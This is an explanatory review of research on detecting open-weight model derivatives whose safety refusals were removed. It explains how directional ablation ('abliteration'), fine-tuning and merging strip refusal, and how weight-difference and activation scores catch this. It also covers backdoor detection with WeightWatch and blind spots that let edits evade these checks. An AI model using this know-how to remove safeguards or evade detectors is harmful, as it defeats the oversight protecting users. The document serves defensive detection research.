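# Detecting removed refusal and safety behaviour in derivative open-weight models

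## How refusal is trained into a model and how derivatives lose it

Training shapes a large language model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numerical parameters. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer the model through a website or programming interface. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights for download. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and several Mistral models. Anyone with a model's files can run it on their own hardware, change it and publish the changed version.

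A derivative model is a changed version of an open-weight model. Its maker may edit the weights directly, continue training on new data (fine-tuning), average the weights with those of another model (merging), or store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine (quantisation). Derivatives circulate mainly through model hubs, websites that host model files alongside the uploader's description (the model card). The best known is Hugging Face. Many derivatives are made for ordinary purposes, such as better performance in one language or profession. Others are made to remove the refusal of harmful requests, which the original developer put in on purpose. Uploaders advertise these as "uncensored" or "abliterated", and Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, notes that they appear within days of a major release. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting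 Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, cites a survey that identified thousands of such models on Hugging Face.

A hub that hosts such files, or a company about to build a product on one, may want to check whether a model has lost its refusals before the public starts using it. The usual test is to send the model harmful requests and read its answers. Messenger describes this test as slow, incomplete and easy to evade. Messenger and Hurtado instead examine the model's internals, comparing the candidate model (the derivative being tested) with a reference model (the trusted original release), although one of Messenger's two checks needs no reference. This research is new and its samples are small. Messenger examined 14 models, and Hurtado evaluated a detector on 94.

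### What training puts in, and what stays on the server

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) names reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional methods as the dominant approach. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a scoring model on their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. If raters prefer polite refusals to working answers when requests are dangerous, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Constitutional methods replace much of the human rating with a written list of principles, which a model uses to criticise and rewrite answers. A simpler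 alternative is to fine-tune the model on example conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests.

All of these methods change the same weights that hold the model's other abilities. A typical open-weight chat model has no list of banned topics or separate refusal module whose absence a checker could detect.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add protections around it. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending open weights against refusal removal, lists input filters, rate limits, monitoring and access that the company can revoke. Some operators also add a guard model, which labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe; Li and colleagues give Meta's Llama Guard as an example. None of these protections come with the chat model's downloaded weights. Someone running those weights faces only the refusals that post-training left in them, and can spend as much time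 and computing power as they have on removing them. A guard model also doesn't help a hub inspect an uploaded model because, as Hurtado points out, it scores what a model generates, not the model itself.

### The refusal direction

The chat models in these studies are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a transformer carries a long vector of numbers up the stack. At every layer an attention component, which draws in information from earlier tokens, adds its output to the vector, and then a small network called the MLP, which works on one token at a time, adds its own:

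vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations there. It has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion one, so each activation vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. By 2024, interpretability researchers had evidence that models represent many concepts, including truth and sentiment, roughly as directions in this space.

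Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the idea to refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For a given layer and token position, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

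r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

The length of r is the distance between the two groups, and its direction is the line along which they differ. The researchers computed one such vector for each of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and tested the effects of removing and adding it. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. When the researchers removed the component along r from every activation, refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe answers. When they added r to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, the models refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because it could be dangerous.

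Directional ablation, popularly called "abliteration", permanently edits the weights so that the matrices that write into the residual stream can no longer write along r. This has exactly the same effect as erasing r while the model runs. The edit needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and it leaves most other abilities nearly unchanged. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the edited models mostly scored within the margin of error of the originals. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where scores dropped by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of the five families.

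Refusal can depend on the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions that operators often place before every conversation, as well as on the weights. In the same paper, the ablated Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of 159 harmful requests from another test set, HarmBench, when it had its default system prompt, and with 79.9% when it had none. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Some of the edited Llama 2's remaining resistance therefore comes from text that anyone running the model can delete.

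Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger. Later work by Zhao and colleagues, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, finds a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. It also shows that some prompts suppress refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. A detector that looks only for a difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts could therefore find that difference in a model that no longer refuses.

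### One direction or several

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the strict claim that a single direction carries refusal. The researchers searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and found cones of them. A cone here is the set of all combinations, with no negative weights, of a few basis directions, and every direction inside it should control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, although the weakest directions sampled from a cone grew weaker as its dimension rose. They also found that two directions at right angles need not be independent, since erasing one can weaken the other in later layers. Under a stricter definition of independence, which requires that erasing one direction leave the expression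 of the other unchanged at every layer, they found several directions that each affect refusal.

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, agree that there are several directions but dispute their arrangement. Their directions lie close to one another and to the original mean difference, so the cone method, which requires directions to be at right angles, may discard meaningful ones. The effect of the extra directions depends heavily on the model. In Qwen 2.5 3B, erasing the single direction produced compliance with 88% of 159 HarmBench requests, and erasing several raised this to 94%. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 15% and 88%. In Llama 2 7B, they measured 0% with a single direction and say that they could not reproduce the 22.6% reported by Arditi and colleagues, so even the single-direction baseline is sensitive to the set-up.

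*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles these results. The researchers computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which covered hate speech and crime but also questions too vague to answer and requests beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B the directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles). Yet adding any of them to the activations increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removal had less uniform effects. Across three models, erasing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were vague or beyond their abilities. A derivative can therefore still decline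 some questions after losing most of its safety refusals.

The single mean difference remains the standard measurement for detection because it is easy to compute and captures a large part of refusal in many models. A check based on it alone can miss edits that work along other directions.

### How derivatives lose refusal

Directional ablation is the most direct route, and the name now covers several kinds of edit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes later methods that remove the direction more gently to limit side effects, others that remove several directions or a cone, and a recent kind that adjusts weight matrices by optimisation without using directions. Two models with the same label may therefore have been edited differently. Messenger compared an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 8B with an "abliterated" Gemma 2 9B and found from their model cards that the makers had used different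 procedures. The Gemma uploader reported that the standard edit had not worked as well on that architecture.

Fine-tuning is an older way to remove refusals. Arditi and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that training on malicious examples is enough to undo a model's guardrails, and that fine-tuning can weaken them even when the data is benign. Some derivatives therefore lose refusals by accident, while makers of uncensored fine-tunes remove them deliberately, often by training on conversations with the refusals filtered out. The Dolphin models are a well-known example, though Messenger describes them in one place as trained from scratch on filtered data and in another as fine-tuned from a base model. The names of the two releases he tested include "llama3" and "llama3.1", which fits the second description better.

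Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training, usually by some kind of average, in the hope of getting the strengths of each. If one parent has lost its refusals, the merged model may lose some too, depending on the proportions. There is little direct evidence on how merging affects refusals. Hurtado's evaluation includes merges only among its 37 benign derivatives, which a detector should not flag, so it gives no detection rate for merges with an uncensored parent.

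A model may also lack refusals because it was never trained to refuse. Several developers publish the base model alongside the chat model, and someone may redistribute or deploy the base version without noticing the difference. Messenger gave each model he tested 20 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 75% and 88% for compliance, close to the range of the uncensored derivatives.

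### Why the label does not settle the matter

Hubs carry information about how models were trained and modified in names, tags and model cards, but uploaders write it, and it is often incomplete or wrong. DarkIdol, an uncensored derivative of Llama 3.1 8B that scored 97% for compliance on Messenger's 20 prompts, has no public account of its training. An attacker who swaps the weights behind a reputable name will leave the label unchanged. Accurate labels can also mislead. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 is an official release whose name marks it as instruction-tuned, which many users would take to include safety training, but it scored 95% for compliance. The seven official instruction-tuned models in the set ranged from 5% for Gemma 2 9B to 95% for Mistral. With 20 prompts per model, each answer moves the score by up to five points, and Messenger classified answers by looking for stock refusal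 phrases, but neither weakness could explain such a wide range.

Instead of trusting the label, a checker can ask the candidate model harmful questions. The answers show how the model responds to those questions now, but not whether it ever refused them. A maker can also train a model to refuse well-known test prompts and still answer other harmful ones.

The first question is whether the model has changed at all. If the original publisher has released a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, a match proves that the candidate is the same file. A different hash shows only that the file has changed, which also happens when someone quantises the model or converts its format.

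Hurtado notes that comparing weights alone can show that a model was edited but cannot prove that its refusal was removed. Ordinary fine-tunes, merges and extra safety training also change the weights. Conversely, a model that complies with nearly every request may be unchanged from its developer's release, as the Mistral case illustrates.

Different edits leave different traces, so the kind of edit that removed refusal determines which checks can work. Messenger's first check, which needs no reference model, flagged the ablated Llama but passed the ablated Gemma. Comparing each model with its original release caught both. DarkIdol, which had lost nearly all its refusals through fine-tuning, also passed the first check, and Messenger concludes that neither check would expose it.

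## What removing refusal leaves in the weights

Anyone who has both the reference model and the candidate can subtract one from the other. For each weight matrix W, the weight difference is

ΔW = W in the reference model − W in the candidate model

If the maker of the derivative left a matrix unchanged, its ΔW contains only zeros. Otherwise ΔW contains every change to that matrix, regardless of what is written in the model card. ΔW is far too big to read directly, since a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, a normal size in a 14-billion-parameter model, has 26 million entries. A detector therefore has to summarise the pattern of the change, and directional ablation produces a very simple pattern.

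### Splitting a change into components

The weight checks focus on two matrices in each layer, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) calls them writers, because a layer adds to the residual stream only through them. Each column of a writer is the vector that one hidden unit adds to the residual stream when it is active. A hidden unit is a number that the attention component or the MLP computes.

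Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and each v is a vector of length 1, and uvᵀ is the grid formed by multiplying every entry of u by every entry of v. The u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. Each singular value σ gives the strength of its component, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that, inside a transformer, v is a pattern of activity across the hidden units, u is the direction in the residual stream that the model writes along when that pattern occurs, and σ is the gain. Each component of ΔW therefore means that the model now writes more, or less, in direction u when the hidden units show pattern v.

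The rank of a matrix is the number of components with a nonzero singular value. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, called the matrix's energy, so each component's share of the change is its squared singular value divided by that sum. Reversing the order of the subtraction flips the sign of ΔW but doesn't change its singular values.

### One removed direction, one component

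From here on, let r stand for the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Directional ablation replaces each matrix W that writes into the residual stream with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

which is the form that *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses. The term rᵀW is a row of numbers, one for each hidden unit, and each number measures how far that unit's column points along r. Multiplying r by this row rebuilds the part of W that lies along r, and the edit takes away exactly that part. So

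ΔW = W − W′ = r(rᵀW)

The difference between the original and edited weights is the column r multiplied by the row rᵀW, so it has rank one. Its only nonzero singular value is the length of rᵀW, and the corresponding left singular vector, u₁, is r. A checker can therefore recover the removed direction from the weights without running the model, except for its sign, since reversing both u₁ and v₁ leaves the difference unchanged.

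A small example shows the pattern. Let r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let W have the rows (2, 3, 2), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 2, −2). Then rᵀW = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and ΔW has the rows

(1.2, 0.6, 1.2)
(1.6, 0.8, 1.6)
(0, 0, 0)

Every row is a multiple of (2, 1, 2) and every column is a multiple of r. The squared entries add up to 9, which is 3², so the single component accounts for the whole change.

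The same r appears in every matrix that the maker edited, so all the ΔWs placed side by side form a single matrix that also has rank one. Only the row rᵀW varies, because each matrix wrote along r by a different amount. The pattern also holds in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that divides its MLPs among many interchangeable "experts". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* edited each expert's matrix separately but used one direction for all of them. Some makers instead compute a new direction for each layer. Each ΔW then still has rank one, but u₁ changes from layer to layer.

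### The rank-one energy share

Hurtado turns this into a score, the rank-one energy share. For one matrix it is

E1 = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

and for a model it is the average over the two writers in each layer of the middle third of the stack. In a 32-layer model that means 24 matrices, in layers 10 to 21. E1 runs from near 0, for a change spread evenly over many components, to 1, for a change with only one. The ablated matrix above has E1 = 9/9 = 1.

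Now suppose that somebody fine-tunes a model and that one of its 3×3 matrices changes by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 along the diagonal and by nothing elsewhere. Those three numbers are also the singular values, so

E1 = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.09 / 0.17 ≈ 0.53

The example makes fine-tuning look more like ablation than it is, because a 3×3 matrix has at most three components, so its E1 can't fall below a third. Real matrices have hundreds or thousands. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, and measured the strongest component's share of the change, averaged over all attention and MLP matrices. It was 3.8% to 4.2% in Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 5.5% to 9.6% in SmolLM2 360M, compared with about 0.5% in random matrices of the same shapes. The writers differ even more from ablation. Altaf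 also reports stable rank, which for a single matrix is 1/E1. His figures for the instruction-tuned Qwen work out at about 51 for the attention output projection and 125 for the MLP down-projection, or E1 values of roughly 0.02 and 0.01.

The difference comes from how the edits are made. Ablation is a single calculation, which *INSEP* calls a "closed-form weight edit". Altaf's instruction fine-tunes took about 1,840 optimiser steps each, and every step adds many small corrections in somewhat different directions. The sum has a few strong components and a long tail of weak ones, which holds most of the energy.

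Narrow training can concentrate the weight change in a few directions. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, prove that repeated gradient steps on one fixed input to a matrix produce a rank-one change. In *Behemoth* (2026), a study of unlearning on synthetic data, full fine-tuning to make a single edit produced changes that mostly fitted into fewer than 40 of 256 possible components. But narrow training can't be the whole explanation, because Altaf's most concentrated updates came from training on text with its words scrambled. The top component of those updates held 9% of the energy in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2, and Altaf doesn't know why they were so concentrated.

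LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product becomes the change. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) explains that this change has at most as many nonzero singular values as the rank the trainer chose. With a LoRA rank of 8, E1 is at least one eighth, so a harmless LoRA fine-tune can score far above a full one. Hurtado also reports that E1 stayed high in six full fine-tunes of Qwen models even as they became uncensored, which is hard to reconcile with Altaf's figures.

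Counting components would be a poor substitute for E1. When Altaf counted the singular values above 1% of the largest, the instruction-tuned Qwen update had 97% of full rank and pure noise had 99.6%. Rounding also distorts the count, because publishers usually store weights in a 16-bit format, which adds a little noise to every entry and creates many tiny components. These hardly affect E1, because squaring makes them even smaller.

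### Removing several directions

Many models carry refusal along more than one direction, and some makers remove several. In the example above, suppose the maker removes r and also s = (0, 0, 1). The row sᵀW is (1, 2, −2), which has length 3 like rᵀW and lies at right angles to it. ΔW now has two components of equal strength, and

E1 = 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5

This is lower than the 0.53 of the toy fine-tune, even though the edit is a deliberate ablation. Removing k directions from a matrix changes it by at most k components, so E1 can be as low as 1/k. The minimum is 0.33 for three directions and 0.2 for five, the dimension of the largest refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

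Hurtado argues that multi-direction removals "stay low-rank in weight space", so E1 "keeps firing" where a check based on a single refusal direction would miss them. These removals are low-rank, with five components out of a possible 5,120, but that doesn't mean E1 will detect them. E1 measures whether one component dominates, which depends on how strongly the original matrix wrote along each of the removed directions.

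How much this matters depends on the cut-off. When Hurtado uses E1 alone, he flags models at 0.5 or above, which caught 90% of 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged 22% of 37 benign ones. An edit that removes two equally strong directions scores exactly 0.5, and one that removes three scores below it. A lower cut-off could catch such edits, since even 0.2 is well above what Altaf measured for ordinary full fine-tuning, but it would also flag more LoRA fine-tunes.

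Hurtado's results support his claim only in part. His full detector, which adds an activation measurement to E1, missed 4 of the 57 uncensored models, and he describes all four as ordinary ablations rather than multi-direction ones. But he gives no separate E1 values for the multi-direction models, and his bibliography describes the tool he associates with them as making a directional edit layer by layer. If it removes one direction from each matrix, with a different direction in each layer, every ΔW has rank one and E1 stays at 1, even though the model has lost several directions overall. Catching those models would be little evidence about edits that remove several directions from the same matrix.

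He also ran a controlled test in which he removed a direction orthogonal to the refusal direction. E1 was 1.0, as it must be when only one direction is removed, and the model still refused. The test confirms that E1 responds to any single-direction edit, including one that leaves refusal intact. So E1 can be relied on when one component dominates each matrix, but the claim remains untested for removals of several comparable directions from the same matrix.

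### WeightWatch

Hurtado credits E1 to WeightWatch, which Zhong and Raghunathan introduced for a different problem, finding behaviours that fine-tuning may have planted in a model without users knowing. Publishers often release fine-tuned models without their training data, so users can't check it for the cause of such behaviours. The standard example is a backdoor, where a model refuses harmful requests as usual unless a secret trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Most methods for finding such behaviour in activations need examples of it, which the user doesn't have. Jain and colleagues had earlier found that safety fine-tuning changes activations most along the top singular vectors of the weight difference, and Zhong and Raghunathan extended this to fine-tuning in general.

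WeightWatch subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection in every layer. It takes the singular value decomposition of each difference and keeps the left singular vectors of the 20 strongest components, which gives 40 directions per layer. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activation at any token. If a token's similarity in a new input falls outside any of these ranges, WeightWatch flags the input and widens the range. It can also erase that direction from the activations as the model runs.

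The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next ordinary input has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum along a given direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs, that is 2%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the WeightWatch monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, using a mixture of two public collections of chatbot conversations as ordinary traffic. It flagged between 56% and 100% of the responses to prompts that contained the trigger, and on average no more than 1.04% of ordinary conversations. It worked best where the weight change was most concentrated. Detection was 100% for four of the five LoRA backdoors, while the three kinds of full fine-tune averaged 99%, 56% and 73%, with individual checkpoints ranging from 8% to 100%. On five other models,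 with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2% or less. A comparison method that measured only the size of the activation change caught between 11.5% and 97.4%.

The WeightWatch tests also covered three models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" something. WeightWatch flagged 91% of responses to questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of responses on harmful subjects in a model trained to break down when asked about them. In the third model, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36%. False positives stayed below 1.8%. Erasing the flagged directions from the third model's activations restored 77% of its original score on the biology test, so at least some of the leading components control the behaviour that the training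 changed.

The researchers also compared the ordinary chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models and looked at which conversations produced the most extreme values along the monitored directions. In all three, many of these conversations were malicious requests or attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and the researchers think these directions probably reflect the models' safety mechanisms.

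Even so, WeightWatch monitors inputs and was not designed to detect refusal removal. Petrowitsch and colleagues left it out of their comparison of detection methods because it scores inputs rather than models. If someone ran it unchanged on a fully ablated model, it would probably miss the edit. The strongest direction in each weight difference would be r, but the ablated model no longer writes anything along r, so every activation would have zero similarity to r and no input could fall outside the normal range. Hurtado borrowed WeightWatch's decomposition, but E1 keeps only the singular values, whereas WeightWatch uses the singular vectors to monitor inputs.

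Petrowitsch and colleagues interpreted the leading u's directly by translating each one into the words it makes more or less likely. They trained copies of Qwen 3.5 4B with five hidden behaviours, one of which was to stop refusing when a trigger word appeared. Refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high in that model's weight difference. They also ranked high in a control model trained on the same prompts to refuse every time, and just as high in the LoRA version. The weight difference showed that training had changed refusal, but not whether the model now refused more or less.

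The method also shares blind spots with any check built on ΔW. The two matrices that write to the residual stream stay the same if a model's maker changes only the matrices that read from it. Consistently reordering a model's hidden units also leaves its outputs unchanged but makes ΔW large in every direction. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this weakness and point out that the unusual size of the difference would reveal the reordering.

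### How much of the original weight survives

E1 describes the shape of a change and ignores its size. A maker who removes only half of the refusal component gets ΔW = ½r(rᵀW), which also has rank one and an E1 of 1. Hurtado tested an alternative that measures how much of the reference's writing along a chosen direction the candidate has kept. For a direction v of length 1 and a single matrix, the score is

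δ(v) = 1 − (vᵀW_candidate · vᵀW_reference) / ‖vᵀW_reference‖²

with negative results set to 0. The dot multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the squared length of the reference's row. If the candidate's row equals the reference's, the fraction is 1 and δ is 0. If the candidate writes nothing along v, δ is 1.

In the running example the reference's row along r is (2, 1, 2), with squared length 9. The toy fine-tune changes it to (1.82, 0.84, 2). The products add up to 8.48, so δ(r) = 1 − 8.48/9, or about 0.06. The two scores come apart on the example edits:

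| Change to the example matrix | Squared singular values of ΔW | E1 | δ(r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove r completely | 9, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove half of the part along r | 2.25, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Remove r and an equally strong second direction | 9, 9, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Toy fine-tune | 0.09, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

On these examples, δ separates the two-direction ablation from the fine-tune and measures how much of the direction has been removed, neither of which E1 can do. Negative values are set to 0, so an edit that only made the matrix write more strongly along r would give a δ of 0. The checker needs r to compute δ, and finding r means running the reference model on harmful and benign prompts, while E1 needs only the two sets of weights. If a maker removes refusal along directions that the checker hasn't measured, δ(r) can stay low.

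To reduce that last risk, Hurtado calculates δ for the refusal direction and several others he estimates independently, then takes the highest value across all directions and watched matrices. One heavily altered matrix is therefore enough to raise a model's score. He tested this score on his 57 uncensored and 37 benign models, setting the cut-off on some model families and applying it to a family he had left out. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the rate of correctly cleared models, was 0.82, compared with 0.81 for E1 alone and 0.89 for E1 combined with the activation measurement. With so few models, the gap between 0.82 and 0.81 is not meaningful, so δ's theoretical advantage didn't show up on real derivatives.

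## What removing refusal leaves in the activations

The weight difference shows how a model's matrices were changed, but a checker has to run the model to see how its processing of harmful requests has changed. The checker passes harmful and benign prompts through the model, reads the residual stream at the last token before the model replies, and compares the two groups of activations. After an edit that removes refusal, the groups may lie closer together or differ along a new direction, though in some models neither happens.

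### From prompt pairs to a class separation

The prompts come in pairs that differ in harmfulness and in as little else as possible. Messenger pairs a question about building an explosive device at home with the same question about a birdhouse. Hurtado took 500 harmful prompts from public test sets, 379 of them from AdvBench, and wrote a benign partner for each that matches its topic and begins with the same verb. A random mixture of everyday requests would also differ from the harmful prompts in subject and wording, and those differences would affect the measurement.

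Let the gap vector, g, be the harmful mean minus the benign mean, the difference that defines the refusal direction. Dividing g by its length gives a direction of length 1. The dot product of an activation with that direction is the activation's projection, meaning its position along the line. The class separation is then

σ = (mean projection of harmful prompts − mean projection of benign prompts) / s

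where s is the pooled standard deviation, the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. This σ is unrelated to the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of a weight difference.

Suppose that harmful prompts have a mean projection of 6 and benign prompts a mean of 2, and that s is 0.8. The separation is 4/0.8, or 5σ. After somebody edits the model, the means are 3.0 and 2.2 with the same spread, so the separation falls to 0.8/0.8, or 1σ. If the projections are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about 0.6% of prompts in the original model and about 31% in the edited one.

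### Comparing the candidate with the reference

A checker can compute σ from the candidate alone, but σ varies widely among healthy models. Messenger measured seven official instruction-tuned releases. Excluding Mistral 7B Instruct, which barely refuses, their separations on harmful content ranged from 4.55σ to 8.37σ. The highest-scoring model could lose 45% of its separation and still score above the lowest. With a reference model, the checker can measure how far the candidate has moved from its starting point.

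One such measure is direction similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between the two models' gap vectors:

direction similarity = cos θ = (g_cand · g_ref) / (|g_cand| |g_ref|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

Hurtado's measure is the activation gap ratio, ρ. He takes the refusal direction from the reference model only and projects both models' activations onto it. At a single layer, ρ is the candidate's difference between mean projections divided by the reference's. In the example above, this is 0.8/4, or 0.2, provided that all four means are projections onto the reference's direction. He measures the difference at every layer in the middle third of the stack, averages these for each model, and divides the candidate's average by the reference's. An intact candidate scores near 1, and ρ falls towards 0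 as refusal disappears. Flagging every model with a ρ below 0.5 caught 63% of his 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged 14% of the 37 benign ones.

### Length times angle

The two comparisons are closely related. The reference's gap vector lies exactly along its own direction, so its projection there is its full length, |g_ref|. The candidate's gap vector has a projection of |g_cand| cos θ on the same line. Dividing one by the other gives

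ρ = (|g_cand| / |g_ref|) × cos θ

So ρ is the ratio of the two gap lengths, multiplied by the direction similarity. Across several layers, it is the average of these products, weighted by the length of the reference's gap at each layer. The identity is exact if the checker uses the same prompts to find the direction and to measure the gaps, and approximate otherwise.

A two-dimensional example shows how the measures can differ. The reference has a gap vector of (4, 0), and the spread is 0.8 in every direction. Each σ uses the model's own direction, as in Messenger's method.

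| Model | Gap vector | Gap length | σ | Direction similarity | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | (4, 0) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap shrunk | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gap turned | (2.4, 3.2) | 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gap shrunk and turned | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the third row, the direction has rotated by 53 degrees but σ is unchanged, because σ measures how well the two groups separate along a direction fitted separately to each model. Messenger points out that this need not be the original refusal direction, and one of the two ablated models in his set kept a high σ in this way. σ also divides the gap between the groups by their spread. If an edit shrank every activation to a fifth of its size, the gap and the spread would shrink together, so σ would still be 5, while ρ would be 0.2.

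ρ alone cannot show whether the gap shrank or turned. A value of 0.2 could come from a gap one fifth as long that points the same way, or from a gap of the original length that has turned by 78 degrees. Direction similarity is also needed to tell which happened.

For the same geometric reason, a complete ablation usually leaves a small positive ρ instead of 0. Many makers take the refusal direction from one layer and remove it everywhere, but the reference's direction changes somewhat from layer to layer. Suppose the removed direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the local one at some layer, and nothing else in the activations changes. The edit then leaves the part of the gap perpendicular to the removed direction, which has √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44, of the original length. The cosine between the remaining gap and the original one is also 0.44, so ρ is 0.44², or 0.19.

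When Hurtado removed the reference's refusal direction, ρ fell to about 0, and a guard model judged 75% of the edited model's answers to harmful prompts unsafe. When he removed a direction at right angles to it, which left refusal intact, ρ stayed at 0.99. He counts the second edit as an escape from the activation check, but that model gave no unsafe answers, so a ρ near 1 was correct. A real miss would be a model that complies with harmful prompts after losing other refusal directions while its ρ stays high, and this test included no such model.

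### The Activation-based Model Scanner

Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built σ and direction similarity into an open-source tool, the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), and described it in *IEEE Access* in 2026. The scanner measures three concepts with 16 prompt pairs each. For harmful content, it compares dangerous questions with similar innocent ones. For injection resistance, it compares attempts to override the model's instructions with ordinary instructions. For refusal capability, it compares requests that a model should refuse, such as writing malware, with requests like writing a script to organise files. Since this is also a comparison of harmful and benign prompts, it tests whether the model refuses no more directly than the harmful content measure does.

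For each concept, the scanner records last-token activations at layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the layer with the largest separation. A full scan takes 96 passes through the model, generates no text, and runs in 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU. Messenger estimates that HarmBench takes 30 to 60 minutes.

Tier 1 needs no reference. It takes the lowest σ among the three concepts and returns PASS above 3.5σ, WARNING from 2.0σ to 3.5σ, and CRITICAL below 2.0σ. Tier 2 compares the candidate with a stored record of the reference, and requires a direction similarity above 0.8 and a σ within 20% of the reference's. The third model in the table above would pass Tier 1 but fail Tier 2 because its similarity is 0.6. The tool's Python Package Index page, *AMS*, gives a looser similarity cut-off of 0.7, so whether an edit that turned the direction to a cosine of 0.75 meets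 the similarity requirement depends on which document the operator follows.

### How far the direction turns anyway

A cut-off of 0.8 allows the refusal direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Whether that is generous depends on how much the direction turns for reasons unrelated to tampering, such as the choice of prompts. Joad and colleagues recomputed it from 100 tiny random subsets of prompts and found an average similarity of 0.96 to a fixed reference direction, with none below 0.90. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports similarities above 0.9 under resampling in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early-to-middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3 8B. In those layers, the same model measured twice with different prompts could fail Tier 2. The scanner avoids part of this noise by giving both models identical prompts.

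Instruction fine-tuning also moves the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked it in three language models and found that it drifted in all of them, most of all early in training.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use refusal directions, averaged over layers, to identify which family a model belongs to. They compared popular derivatives of seven base models with their parents. Similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 for quantised copies, 0.80 to 0.96 for LoRA adapters, 0.68 to 0.93 for fine-tunes and 0.67 to 0.79 for merges. All seven merges, two of the seven fine-tunes and one LoRA adapter (0.80 after rounding) fall below 0.8. Two derivatives with deliberately broken safety training scored about 0.5, but a pruned Llama 3.1 8B, with many of its weights deleted, scored 0.30 against a quantised copy of the same model.

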